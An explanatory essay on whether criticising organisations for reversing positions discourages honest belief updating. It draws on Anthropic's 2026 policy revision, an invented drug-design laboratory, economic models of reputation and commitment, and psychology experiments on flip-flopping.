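# Criticising organisations for changing their positions, and its effect on belief updating

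## What an organisation changes when it changes position

A reversal here is a public change from one stated view, plan or promise to an incompatible one. Some people think that attacking organisations for reversals makes their staff afraid to admit mistakes, while others think that excusing reversals makes promises worthless.

Both opinions came up in February 2026, when the AI company Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published policy on the safeguards its models need as their capabilities grow. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who had led the work on the new version, defended it and asked readers to judge the changes on their merits. Oliver Habryka, of the forum LessWrong, replied in the comments that a company has committed to nothing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. They disagree partly about what kind of statement the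 old policy was, a question that comes up in many disputes over reversals.

### Forecasts, strategies and commitments

A forecast is a statement of what someone expects to happen. A strategy is a plan someone chooses because it seems best now, with no promise to keep to it. A commitment is a statement meant to let other people count on the speaker's future conduct, even if keeping it becomes a burden.

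Tarn is an invented laboratory that builds AI models for designing medicines. Its directors publish three statements. They expect that in 2031 regulators will approve the first medicine designed wholly by an AI model, and they put the chance of approval before 2030 at 30 per cent. They also say they will spend half of their research budget on a method for tracing how a model arrives at a molecule. Finally, they say they will not sell any model until outside testers have had four weeks with it. A year later, the directors move the expected date to 2029, close the research programme and release a model that no outsider has tested. A newspaper could fairly report three U-turns in a year.

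The directors owe their audience something different in each case. With the forecast, they owe consistency with the evidence. They have no obligation to keep the old date, and they would deserve criticism if important trial results came in and they left it unchanged. With the research programme, they owe consistency with the aim they gave for it. If the aim was to catch dangerous molecules and a cheaper method catches more of them, consistency means closing the programme. Decency may require some notice to the staff, but the directors never told anyone that the funding would continue.

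The testing promise is different because it is useful only if Tarn will keep it even when that is inconvenient. If Tarn will send models to testers only while its directors think this worthwhile, outsiders learn only the directors' current opinion from the promise. The directors are therefore obliged to keep it unless the people they promised release them or an escape clause applies (a condition, stated in advance, under which the commitment lapses).

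Economists who study central banks make nearly the same distinction. *Macroeconomic Effects of FOMC Forward Guidance* (Evans, Fisher and colleagues, 2012) calls a bank's statements about future interest rates "Delphic" when they only predict, like the oracle at Delphi, and "Odyssean" when they bind the bank to something it will later want to get out of, as Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast. Its leading example is from January 2012, when the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee said that it anticipated exceptionally low rates until "late 2014". Observers disagreed about whether this was a promise. The statement was a forecast of the committee's own behaviour if its usual way of setting rates pointed to a first rise in late 2014, but a promise to delay the rise until then if its usual way pointed to an earlier one.

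### Why a good forecaster sometimes reverses

Updating means changing a belief in response to evidence, by as much as the evidence warrants. Bayes' rule gives the amount. Tarn's directors start at 30 per cent for an approval before 2030, and then a medicine designed by a model passes a mid-stage trial. Suppose that a pass at this point has an 80 per cent chance if an approval is coming before 2030, and a 20 per cent chance if it is not. The new probability is

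(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.20) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

One trial moved the directors from "probably not" to "probably". If the medicine had failed, the same rule would have lowered their estimate to about 10 per cent. Before the result, they should have put the chance of a pass at 38 per cent. The two possible new estimates, weighted by their chances, average 30 per cent, which is where the directors began. In general, anyone who expects the next piece of evidence to raise or lower their estimate on average should have changed it already.

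A forecaster who never reverses position is doing something wrong. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 30 per cent chance and judges the odds well, about thirty of them will happen. For each of those thirty, the forecaster has to move from "probably not" to "yes" at some point, even if only on the day it happens.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) provides a benchmark for how much crossing back and forth is reasonable. It proves that for someone who follows Bayes' rule, the total movement of a belief equals, on average, the fall in their uncertainty. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p, and uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 per cent and zero at either end. Tarn's expected squared change is about 0.067, which matches the average fall in uncertainty from 0.21 to about 0.143.

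A forecaster who moves from 30 per cent to 70, back to 30 and then to 70 has accumulated 0.48 of movement and is as uncertain as at the start. One who rises from 30 per cent to certainty in seven steps of ten points has accumulated only 0.07 of movement while reducing uncertainty by 0.21. Either pattern can occur once by chance, but habitual swings suggest that the forecaster overreacts to news, and habitual slow climbs suggest that the forecaster takes in evidence too slowly or reveals conclusions in stages.

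This does not guarantee that a particular update is a good one. The 80 and the 20 in the calculation are judgements, and two honest people who disagree about them will reach different conclusions. A new forecast may well be a reason for a new strategy, but it does not release anyone from a commitment. Tarn's directors did not make their promise of outside testing conditional on their forecasts staying the same.

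### Four complaints about a reversal

People who object to Tarn's U-turns could mean any of four things, and critics tend to run them together.

They may think the new position is wrong, for example because 2029 is too early or because selling a model without outside tests is dangerous. To support this, they would need evidence about medicines and models, and they would need the same evidence if Tarn had held the position from its first day.

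Or they may think that the directors stated the old position too confidently. A single wrong forecast does not show this, since events given a 30 per cent chance should happen fairly often. Comparing the stated probabilities with the results over many forecasts would be better evidence, as would records showing that the directors had doubts at the time and left them out. Commitments can be overconfident too. If the directors had no idea whether any outside tester could do the work in four weeks, they were already at fault when they made the promise.

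To show that Tarn broke a promise, critics must show that its words or conduct invited people to count on the testing, that a release went ahead without it, and that no escape clause or consent covers the case. Whether outside testing is a good idea has little bearing on this. Directors who have since learned that the tests catch nothing may have an excuse for breaking the promise, perhaps a very good one, but they still broke it. Karnofsky's appeal to the merits therefore does not answer Habryka's objection, which is about a promise.

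The remaining complaint is that the stated reason is not the real one. Tarn's directors say that the tests were useless, but a critic suspects the real reason was that a rival was about to launch. Fritz, in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, argues that a genuine change of mind is never hypocrisy, because hypocrisy depends on what people believe as well as on what they say and do. Outsiders cannot see beliefs, so they have to judge from what the person stands to gain, how quickly the change came, how often the person has changed before, and how detailed the explanation is. One of his cases is the American politician Kirsten Gillibrand, who had a perfect rating from the National Rifle Association as a member of the House of Representatives and an F within roughly a year of taking over a Senate seat in 2009.

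The speed and the advantage both look bad for her. They would look equally bad if the move had brought her new constituents and better arguments, so they justify suspicion but do not settle the matter. Watching her face would not settle it either, because in research Fritz cites, people told lies from truth 54 per cent of the time. Documents are better evidence. If Tarn's minutes show that the directors fixed the launch date in March and first discussed the value of testing in May, they support the critic's suspicion.

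### When a statement counts as a commitment

People may disagree about whether Tarn promised anything, and rereading the page will not always settle the question. Suppose a line at the bottom allowed the directors to revise it at any time, but Tarn's recruiters told applicants the testing rule was ironclad, and a chemist turned down another job because of it. The recruiters' assurances are then evidence of a commitment, despite the revision clause. The chemist's decision is an example of reliance, which means acting on the belief that a statement will hold. Habryka describes a similar conflict at Anthropic, where the RSP's text always allowed revision but, he reports, employees told him that it bound the company.

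Many philosophers trace the duty to keep promises to the expectations that promises create, but they disagree about what triggers it. On T. M. Scanlon's view, given in full in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), the duty arises whenever one person deliberately leads another to expect an action, knowing that the other wants assurance and intending to give it, and both are openly aware of this. The first person must then act as expected unless the other consents to a change or some special justification applies. If the recruiters spoke for Tarn, this would bind the laboratory to every applicant who wanted the assurance, including those who lost nothing. Judith Jarvis Thomson treats a promise as an invitation to rely on the speaker, and on her view a breach wrongs only someone who suffers a loss by it, which here means the chemist. Neil MacCormick and Peter Singer, among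 others, think the duty is only to prevent harm from reasonable reliance, so a warning before the chemist turned down the other job would have been enough.

Joseph Raz and others object that accounts of this kind blur promising with advising and warning, which also raise expectations. Forecasts raise them too. In February 2021 the Reserve Bank of Australia said that it would not raise its main interest rate until actual inflation was sustainably between 2 and 3 per cent, and that it did not expect this "until 2024 at the earliest". It had given a rule for its own conduct and a forecast of when the rule's condition would be met. The bank raised the rate in May 2022. Many people had taken out mortgages relying on the guidance, as SBS reported in *RBA boss 'sorry' to those who bought homes*, and the governor, Philip Lowe, apologised to them.

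Later that year, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* concluded that the date had come to dominate how the media and markets read the guidance, and that the bank could have done more to stress the conditions. According to The New Daily's *RBA moves to regain public trust after interest rates advice damages reputation* (2022), the bank had considered being more open about the uncertainty but feared that this would "muddy" the message. The bank's conduct and some of its wording also gave borrowers reason to hear a promise. It was holding the yield on three-year government bonds down to a target of 0.1 per cent, and in March 2021 Lowe said that it "remains committed" to that target. In May the board called itself "committed" to keeping monetary conditions highly supportive, just before it repeated its guidance on rates and the 2024 date. The bank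 gave up the yield target in November.

The complaint about overconfidence fits the bank best of the four, because its officials knew of the uncertainty and chose to play it down. The complaint about a broken promise is weaker, since the bank had stated its condition alongside the date. Still, the bank cannot treat the borrowers' reliance on its guidance as a plain misunderstanding, because it issued the guidance to lower borrowing costs and get people spending, and taking out a mortgage is one way of responding to such guidance.

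The person who receives a promise can normally release the other party from it. When a company makes a promise to everyone, there is nobody in particular to ask for release, so a company that rewrites its own policy is in effect releasing itself. Thomas Hobbes thought that promises to oneself do not bind because anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. A policy with a revision clause can still commit the company to something. If Tarn's page had allowed changes only after ninety days' public notice, the chemist could have counted on at least ninety days before any change.

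### How criticism could discourage updating

Suppose newspapers mock Tarn for moving its date to 2029, and later trials go badly, so the evidence points to 2033. The mockery could cause harm in several ways.

The directors might go on believing in the 2029 date and explain away the failed trials because they have defended the date in public. To detect this, a researcher needs to know what they think in private, from confidential forecasts, bets or the dates in their budgets. The researcher also needs to compare them with similar forecasters whom nobody mocked, because people hold on to old views for many other reasons.

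Alternatively, the directors might accept 2033 privately but keep saying 2029 in public, or stop giving dates. They would then change the budget but not the public page. Fritz worries that political leaders who fear being called hypocrites may keep up an old view in public while acting on the new one in private, so that the accusation causes the hypocrisy it condemns. The Reserve Bank of Australia made a milder change to its public statements after 2022. It decided that its guidance would ordinarily be qualitative and that it would not always give any, though it kept publishing economic forecasts. Australians now hear less about where the bank thinks interest rates are heading, but this does not show that its economists have become slower to revise their views. Criticism may not explain all of the change, since the bank also argued that flexible guidance is better suited to an uncertain world.

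The directors might also accept 2033 but announce it six months late. A gap between the date on an internal memo and the date of the announcement would be evidence of this, and the delay would harm people who make decisions in between. Fear of criticism is only one possible cause. The Australian bank had another reason to leave its 2024 guidance unchanged during 2021. It said that shortening the period would have badly hurt the credibility of its bond-yield target.

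Counting reversals would not separate these effects. If Tarn reverses itself less often after a year of bad press, the directors may be hiding their changes of mind. They may also be wording their first statements more carefully, as critics who thought them overconfident wanted.

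## How criticism can suppress updating and make promises credible

An adviser who wants to look competent can gain by ignoring good evidence, even if everyone watching is fair-minded. Economists have been building models of this since the 1990s, and in those models a penalty for reversals does harm. In other models, which grew out of work on economic policy and international crises, the penalty helps because people believe a promise only if breaking it would leave the promiser worse off. Critics may be the only people able to impose that penalty.

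### Bold at first, stubborn later

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, modelled a manager who repeatedly decides how much to invest in one project. In each period the manager receives a private, imperfect signal of how profitable the project is, and abler managers receive more precise signals. Observers can't see the signals, so they judge the manager's ability from the investments they see. The manager wants to look able in every period.

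Observers trying to identify able managers should look for large early changes of estimate and small later ones, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the project's profitability has a variance of 1 before anyone receives a signal, and that the errors in the signals have a variance of 0.25 for an able manager and 1 for a weaker one. The able manager's uncertainty, measured by the variance, falls to 0.20 after one signal and 0.11 after a second, while the weaker manager's falls to 0.50 and then 0.33. A rational person's average squared change of estimate equals the fall in variance, much as Augenblick and Rabin proved for probabilities. The average squared change is therefore 0.80 and then 0.09 for the able manager, and 0.50 and then 0.17 for the weaker one.

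Managers who know this will imitate the pattern. At the start, a large departure from what everyone expected suggests that a manager has precise information, so they act on their first signal more strongly than it warrants. Later, a large change suggests that their earlier information was poor, so they change their investments by less than the new evidence warrants. Prendergast and Stole's old-timers are stubborn because they have a record to protect. The model doesn't assume that people tire or grow fonder of their own ideas with age, and the result doesn't depend on how managers are rewarded, such as with a bonus for taking risks.

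This can happen even when observers judge managers correctly. In the equilibrium that Prendergast and Stole describe, managers of different ability choose different investments, so observers can infer each manager's ability. The distortion persists because observers expect it and would mistake a manager who stopped distorting their investments for a less able one.

### Consistency as a sign of skill

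Armin Falk and Florian Zimmermann have a simpler model, in which people repeat a choice they no longer believe in. They set it out in a working paper, *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), and a later version appeared as *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017). A decision-maker publicly chooses Red or Blue twice, and the same colour is right both times. "Strong" types know which colour is right. "Weak" types receive a private signal before each choice, and the second signal is at least as reliable as the first. The decision-maker gains 1 for a right choice but loses β times the probability that observers assign to the weak type, so β measures how much image matters.

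At the first choice there is no record to be consistent with, and everyone follows their own information. Strong types then have no reason to switch. A weak type whose second signal contradicts a less reliable first one does have a reason, but observers know that strong types never switch, so switching gives the weak type away. Let α be the share of strong types. If everybody repeats the first choice, repeating it leaves observers' estimate at α, while switching lowers it to zero. Consistency is therefore worth αβ to a weak type. Its cost is 1 − 2l, where l is the probability, given both signals, that the first choice was right. The weak type repeats a choice that is probably wrong whenever

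αβ ≥ 1 − 2l

If the two signals are right 60 and 70 per cent of the time, l is about 39 per cent and staying consistent lowers the chance of being right by about 0.22. With equal numbers of strong and weak types, a β of 0.43 is enough to make people ignore the better signal, even though they then care less than half as much about their image as about getting the answer right. If β is small, there is an equilibrium in which everyone follows the evidence. The equilibrium with no switching also depends on an assumption about how observers would interpret a switch, because nobody in it switches. Falk and Zimmermann assume that observers would infer weakness, because strong types would lose most by switching.

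In an experiment testing this idea, people at the University of Bonn estimated how many times the letter "e" appeared in each of two texts, which everyone knew contained the same number. One group of 64 knew that another participant would see the gap between their two estimates and use it to choose between two candidates for a further paid task. For a second group of 72, nobody made such a choice. The average gap was 17 in the first group and 54 in the second.

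The people choosing between candidates picked the more consistent one 75 per cent of the time. Results from the second group suggest this was a sensible rule, since larger gaps went with larger errors (a correlation of 0.43). In the first group, where consistency could win someone a job, this relationship almost disappeared because people without much skill had learned to appear consistent. Nobody in the experiment criticised anyone, so the prospect of being passed over was apparently enough to make them do this.

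### How much a reversal reveals about an expert

Skilled experts sometimes change their minds, unlike Falk and Zimmermann's strong types, who never do. Suppose skilled and unskilled experts are equally common, and each must answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers start out equally likely. A skilled expert's first signal is right 90 per cent of the time and the second 95 per cent. An unskilled expert's first signal is right 60 per cent of the time and the second 70 per cent.

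An expert's signals conflict when exactly one of them is right:

Skilled: 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14

Unskilled: 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.46

If all experts report honestly, 14 per cent of the skilled and 46 per cent of the unskilled will reverse. An observer who sees a reversal should then put the chance of skill at

(0.5 × 0.14) / (0.5 × 0.14 + 0.5 × 0.46) = 0.07 / 0.30 ≈ 0.23

The observer's estimate of the chance that the expert is skilled falls from 50 per cent to 23 after the reversal, but rises to 61 if the expert gives the same answer twice. Yet both kinds of expert are right to reverse when their signals conflict, because the second signal is then correct 68 per cent of the time for skilled experts and 61 per cent for unskilled ones. The observer is also right to think less of an expert who reverses, since unskilled experts do so more often, but this gives every expert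 a reason to hide a reversal.

It might seem that the problem would go away once the true answer came out, because stubborn experts would so often turn out wrong. It shrinks but does not disappear. If observers assume that everyone reports honestly, they will judge like this:

| What observers eventually see | Chance that the expert is skilled |
|---|---|
| Same answer twice, and right | 67% |
| Same answer twice, and wrong | 4% |
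| Reversed, and right | 25% |
| Reversed, and wrong | 20% |

Sticking to a first answer ruins an expert's standing if the answer is wrong, but raises it so much if the answer is right that the gamble is attractive. An unskilled expert with conflicting signals can expect a standing of about 29 per cent by sticking to the first answer and 23 per cent by reversing. For a skilled expert the figures are 24.3 and 23.6 per cent, so there is hardly any incentive to stick.

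Observers who know about the gamble will adjust for it. Suppose experts care only about their expected standing and their first answers are honest. The incentives then balance when about 19 per cent of the unskilled experts with conflicting signals stick to their first answer, while all the skilled ones reverse. Because fewer unskilled experts reverse, a reversal leaves an expert's standing at 27 per cent instead of 23. If some further pressure made 70 per cent of them stick, a reversal would carry no stigma, and if even more of them stuck, it would be a sign of skill.

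*Mind Changes in Designing Reporting Systems* (Li, 2003) models a company owner who receives two reports on a project from an agent who learns more between them. In this model, changing position can be a sign of ability. Average agents are more inclined than smart ones to defend their first report, because they know their later judgement is less reliable. They do so even when the owner has come to see consistency as a sign of an average agent, because an average agent who switches is more likely to switch to the wrong answer.

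Li also asked whether the owner should demand early reports. If she asks only for a final report, the expert has no earlier answer to defend. In the example above, observers who saw only the final answer and the truth would rate an expert at 58 per cent for being right and 14 per cent for being wrong, and every expert would do best by following the better signal. But the owner would lose information, because she can learn from a reversal that the evidence is mixed and that she should perhaps be careful. Li finds that a single report is better when the expert learns nothing between reports, or when average experts improve faster than smart ones.

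Adding a third report can also make average agents less honest in their second. This happens when smart agents will learn a great deal before the third report, because average agents can then look consistent for now and correct themselves later. An organisation that publishes quarterly forecasts may be tempted to delay corrections in the same way.

### Evidence that everyone can see

The penalty in the example exists only because the two kinds of expert reverse at different rates. Suppose now that the government passes a law that changes the correct answer, that no expert could have foreseen it, and that it leads 30 per cent of each kind to reverse. The chance of skill after a reversal is

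(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.50

which is where it started. The size of the change does not matter, and neither does the number of people who make it, as long as the evidence moves the skilled and the unskilled alike.

In the example, 10 per cent of skilled experts and 40 per cent of unskilled ones give a wrong first answer. If public evidence later shows that an expert's first answer was wrong all along, the probability that the expert is skilled falls to 20 per cent. This loss of reputation comes from the original mistake, whether or not the expert retracts it. If the evidence is clear enough that every expert, skilled or unskilled, would retract, the retraction does no further damage. A critic who wants experts to keep learning can hold the first answer against them without penalising them for correcting it.

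This gives organisations a reason to publish the evidence behind a reversal. Tarn, the invented laboratory, will lose less standing over a new forecast if outsiders can read the trial results and see that they would have changed a competent rival's forecast too. If the results are confidential, outsiders can judge Tarn only by the reversal. Even when the results are public, outsiders will often disagree about how much they should have changed a competent person's mind, so publishing them will reduce the penalty but not remove it.

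### Why a promise needs a penalty

Promises give people a second good reason to punish a reversal, besides learning who is skilled. In a 1977 article, *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government that does what is best at every moment can end up worse off than one that binds itself in advance. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, and it could announce that it will never pay for dams to protect them. But once people have built the houses, the dams are worth their cost and a sensible government will build them. People foresee this, so they ignore the announcement and build.

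Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent because it is the best plan beforehand but stops being the best once others have acted on it. The government reverses without having learned anything new, so it and everyone else could have predicted the reversal on the day of the announcement, which isn't possible with an honest update.

Tarn's promise to let outsiders test its models for four weeks before any sale has the same structure. Suppose the promise is worth 60 to Tarn in goodwill and easier hiring if people believe it, and keeping it costs 40. Tarn would gain 20 by making and keeping the promise. But once the chemists have signed their contracts, Tarn has most of the 60 already and can save the 40 by selling early. Applicants who see this will not believe the promise, and Tarn will get nothing from it. If critics would reliably make a breach cost Tarn more than 40, applicants would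 have reason to believe the promise and Tarn would be better off by 20, so an honest company benefits from having critics who would hurt it if it broke its word.

The political scientist James Fearon developed a similar idea for threats between states in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). In his model, two governments dispute something both want, and neither knows how willing the other is to fight. At each moment either one can attack, back down or let the crisis escalate. A leader who escalates in public and then backs down loses support at home, which Fearon called an "audience cost", and this loss grows as the crisis goes on. Governments unwilling to fight therefore tend to back down early, so a government that persists gives the other side some evidence that it is willing to fight. The government whose audience costs rise faster is less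 likely to back down, and Fearon suggested that this gives democracies an advantage in making their threats believable.

The same mechanism is also dangerous, because once audience costs have grown large enough, both governments would rather fight than back down, even though each might have accepted a settlement at the start. Leaders in Fearon's model learn about their opponents, but they never learn that making the threat was a mistake. If they could, the audience costs that made the threat credible would also hold them to it after they knew better. The model assumes that audiences punish leaders for backing down, and experiments are needed to test whether real audiences do.

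### Hypocrisy and false signals

People can also mislead others without making a definite promise, by claiming values they do not hold. Schaefer and Jeffers (2025), in *The function of hypocrisy norms*, argue that people condemn hypocrisy because doing so keeps such claims informative. Their example is a vegan organisation that wants to hire a committed vegan for a comfortable job. Any applicant gains 1 from being hired. The organisation gains 1 from hiring a real vegan, nothing from hiring a meat-eater, and an amount *a* between 0 and 1 from hiring nobody.

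If applicants can lie without consequence, they all claim to be vegans, and the organisation learns nothing from the claim. It will hire only if the share of real vegans among applicants is greater than the threshold a. If half the applicants are vegans and a is 0.6, it hires nobody, including the real vegans.

Suppose that anyone whose words and conduct conflict suffers a penalty c. Impostors still gain by lying if c is below 1, but if c is above 1 they do better to admit what they eat, so the organisation can believe applicants who say they are vegan. Not every hypocrite gets caught, so c must be the expected penalty. If colleagues would discover one impostor in four, their censure must carry a penalty of more than 4 to deter lying.

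Someone who objects to neither meat nor veganism may still despise a person who preaches veganism and eats steak, because that hypocrisy makes it harder to believe the next person who claims to be vegan. The same explanation applies to false claims of commitment in general, whether or not the person making them also blames others.

The model is less useful for changes of mind because its real vegans never lapse, so they can declare their views safely and only impostors risk censure. Suppose instead that one sincere vegan in five will later give up the diet for reasons she could not have foreseen, and that colleagues discover every lapse and every impostor and punish both alike. Censure still has to exceed 1 to deter impostors. But a sincere vegan who declares herself now faces an expected penalty of one fifth of the censure, so she will do it only if the censure is below 5. Between 1 and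 5, the claim stays believable, though some honest people are punished for a deception they did not commit. Above 5, sincere vegans stop declaring themselves too, and an organisation in their position would stop publishing its principles.

### How good the critics' judgement has to be

Breaking a promise is sometimes justified, and a penalty for every breach will stop the justified breaches too. Suppose Tarn might want to sell a model before the outside testers have finished, for one of two reasons. The bad reason is that a rival is about to launch, and keeping the promise would cost Tarn 40 in lost sales. The good reason is that doctors need the model during an epidemic and a public agency has already run equivalent tests. Delay would then do great harm, but mostly to patients, and keeping the promise would cost Tarn only 15.

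Tarn knows which case it is in. Critics see the breach, hear an explanation and decide whether to believe it. They are right 80 per cent of the time in either case, and impose a penalty P if they conclude the reason was bad.

A breach for the bad reason brings an expected penalty of 0.8P. This deters Tarn if it exceeds 40, so P must be above 50. A breach for the good reason brings an expected penalty of 0.2P, because critics misjudge it one time in five. Tarn will go ahead if this is less than 15, so P must be below 75. Any penalty between 50 and 75 therefore deters bad breaches and allows good ones.

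If the critics are right only 60 per cent of the time, the penalty must exceed 66.7 to stop the bad breaches (0.6P > 40) and stay below 37.5 to allow the good ones (0.4P < 15), so no penalty can do both. The table shows what Tarn would do under three penalties.

| Penalty | Critics right 80% of the time | Critics right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Breaks the promise for either reason | Breaks the promise for either reason |
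| 60 | Breaks it only for the good reason | Breaks it only for the bad reason |
| 100 | Keeps it in both cases | Keeps it in both cases |

The moderate penalty in the middle row works well if critics are good judges. If they are poor judges, it stops Tarn from helping in the epidemic and lets it sell early to beat a rival, both of which are the wrong outcome. A moderate penalty is therefore not a safe choice for critics who are unsure of their judgement.

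More generally, let B be what it costs Tarn to keep its word when the reason for breaking it is bad, and G the cost when the reason is good. A penalty can deter bad breaches without deterring good ones only if the critics' accuracy is greater than B / (B + G), which here is 40/55, or about 73 per cent. If the two costs were equal, any accuracy above 50 per cent would be enough. The required accuracy is highest when selfish breaches are very profitable and justified ones benefit mainly other people, as is common for companies under competitive pressure. Anything that helps outsiders check a stated reason, such as dated minutes or the tests that courts apply, raises accuracy and makes a workable penalty more likely.

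When judges are unreliable, the choice is between a low penalty that leaves the promise nearly worthless and a high one that makes it rigid. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) models this choice. People decide whether to contribute to a common project. Contributing normally helps others more than it hurts the contributor, but in times of hardship it hurts the contributor more. Observers see who didn't contribute, but someone who simply preferred not to can pass for a person in hardship with probability ε, the model's measure of plausible deniability. Observers then decide whom to trust in later dealings.

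Two norms can sustain cooperation. Under the flexible norm, observers keep trusting people who appear to have been in hardship, while under the rigid norm they trust only those who contributed, whatever excuse the others have. Whether people contribute in normal times depends on how much they value the future, on a scale from 0 to 1. With Lie-Panis and colleagues' illustrative values and ε at 0.3, everyone above 0.36 contributes in normal times under the flexible norm. The rigid norm lowers this threshold to 0.25, so the opportunists in between also contribute. It also leads people above 0.67 to contribute during hardship, when they give up 2 to provide others with a benefit of 0.75.

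The flexible norm is more efficient, but it lasts only where people are patient enough and excuses are hard enough to fake. As conditions worsen, at first either norm could work, then only the rigid one does, and finally cooperation fails. Lie-Panis and colleagues present no new data, and the hardship they describe, unlike Tarn's epidemic, falls mostly on the person who has to contribute. But if they are right, two reasonable observers can read the facts correctly and still disagree about an excuse because they started with different levels of trust. An observer who thinks Tarn's directors are generally reliable should accept the story about the epidemic, while one who thinks they are opportunists should insist that they keep the promise.

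An audience that only counts how often an organisation changes its position will punish revised forecasts as well as broken promises. The threat of losing 60 points of reputation keeps Tarn to its testing promise, but it would also make Tarn's directors very reluctant to revise their forecasts.

### Many audiences, partial critics and divided organisations

All of these models give the decision-maker a single audience, whereas Tarn has employees, investors, regulators and newspapers. Suppose that its employees, who have read the minutes, judge its reasons correctly 80 per cent of the time and impose a penalty of 60. Their penalty alone would deter unjustified breaches and allow justified ones. Newspapers that judge correctly 60 per cent of the time then add a penalty of 20. The expected penalty for a justified breach rises from 12 to 20, which is more than the 15 that Tarn would save, so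 Tarn keeps its promise through the epidemic. The journalists judged better than chance and acted in good faith, but they made the outcome worse. Investors might have the opposite effect by rewarding the company for an early launch. No one sets the total penalty or necessarily knows how large it is.

Organisations also differ in how much they mind criticism. Schaefer and Jeffers note that the same censure hurts some people more than others, so any given level of it will deter only some of them. It deters those who care most about what others think. A company with loyal customers and no interest in its reputation among researchers could ignore criticism that would silence a more conscientious company.

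Critics in the models have no interests of their own, but some real critics want to damage the organisation. A rival of Tarn's would condemn the early sale whatever the reason for it, and condemning every breach does not separate good ones from bad. No single penalty would work for both, because it would have to be above 40 to stop the bad breaches and below 15 to permit the good ones. Schaefer and Jeffers observe that most of the criticism of Al Gore for living in luxury while campaigning on the climate came from right-wing commentators who normally see nothing wrong with large houses. They allow that such attacks may still deter other people from making false claims. They suggest giving extra credit to people who expose hypocrisy when doing so hurts them or their own side. Schaefer told the University at Buffalo's news service, in Gambini (2025), *New theory explains moral reaction to hypocrisy*,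 that knowing what such blame is for helps people see when someone is misusing it for political purposes.

Friendly critics may be too lenient. Once Tarn has broken its promise, criticism can't undo the damage, and a critic who condemns the company may lose access to its staff or the chance of a job there. The critic may then prefer to let the matter pass, even though everyone would have been better off if Tarn had expected a harsh response. A penalty deters only if it is expected to be imposed, so this is Kydland and Prescott's problem again, with the critic in the place of the government.

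The models also treat the organisation as a single person. Suppose Tarn has nine directors, who voted five to four for the old forecast and now vote five to four against it. The public sees a complete reversal, though only one director has changed her mind or been replaced. The calculation about skilled and unskilled experts does not apply, because it compares two signals received by the same person. A reversal by a divided board is weaker evidence about anyone's competence than the same reversal by a single forecaster, and Tarn could make that clear by publishing the votes.

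When an organisation breaks a promise, the people whose reputations suffer may not be the ones who decided to break it. The recruiters who assured applicants that the testing rule would not change may have believed it, and the directors who later dropped the rule may never have spoken to an applicant. If the laboratory as a whole loses reputation, much of the harm is to employees who argued for keeping the promise, while a director who plans to leave within the year may hardly be affected. The prospect of criticism can still help the employees who want to keep the promise, by giving them an argument that the directors have to take seriously even if they do not care about the testing.

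## Experiments on how audiences judge a change of mind

The models of reputation and of audience costs both depend on how real audiences react to a reversal, and psychologists began testing these reactions in the 1970s. In an experiment that Fritz describes, Allgeier and colleagues (1979) showed psychology students a stranger's answers to survey questions on two occasions. When some of the answers had changed, the students rated the stranger as weaker, more indecisive and a worse leader than when all the answers had stayed the same. The students were given no reason for the changes and could not tell whether the new answers were better. Later researchers varied the kind of opinion that changed and the explanation given for the change.

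### Leaders who abandon a moral stance

Tamar Kreps, Kristin Laurin and Anna Merritt ran 15 studies with more than 5,500 participants for *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?* (2017). According to a University of Utah news release by Adams, they considered that an audience might call a leader who changed position a hypocrite, admire the leader's courage, or react according to whether it liked the new position.

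*Political and business leaders who change their moral stance* (Fradera, 2018) describes one of the studies, in which nearly 800 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read about a member of the US Congress who took a position on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Some read a pragmatic reason for the position, such as the cost of changing government systems, and others read that it was a matter of justice. They rated the politician, then did so again after learning that he or she had changed sides and reading a new statement. In one version, the leader first supports the death penalty because people who commit unforgivable wrongs should get what they deserve. Later the leader still calls it a question of justice, but now says that courts can never be certain of guilt and should not risk killing an innocent person.

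Every politician in the comparison changed position. The researchers were therefore measuring the extra price of having defended the old position on moral grounds, rather than the price of changing instead of standing still. Fritz quotes their count of the results:

| Judgement of leaders whose first stance was moral | Statistically significant | In the predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| More hypocritical | 11 of 15 studies | 15 of 15 |
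| Less effective | 5 of 15 studies | 14 of 15 |
| Less worthy of support | 3 of 5 studies | 4 of 5 |

If moral framing made no difference to rated hypocrisy, all 15 studies would point in the predicted direction about once in 33,000 attempts. The effect is probably real, but it is not large. Fradera calls it modest and says some non-significant results were therefore to be expected. If each study compared two groups of about 185 people, the average implied by the totals, then significant results in 11 of 15 studies suggest a gap of roughly a quarter of a standard deviation in rated hypocrisy, and 5 of 15 suggest a gap of roughly a sixth of a standard deviation in rated effectiveness. With that gap in rated hypocrisy, someone judging the formerly moral leader would give a harsher rating than someone judging the pragmatic one about 57 times in 100.

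People who agreed with the leader's new position still saw the change as hypocritical, though slightly less so. An organisation that adopts its critics' view may therefore still seem hypocritical to them if it once argued the opposite on principle. The researchers found similar reactions to a manager deciding whether to adopt an environmentally friendly supply system, and to business leaders deciding whether to use sex to sell their products. One study used mock attack advertisements that accused an opponent of flip-flopping.

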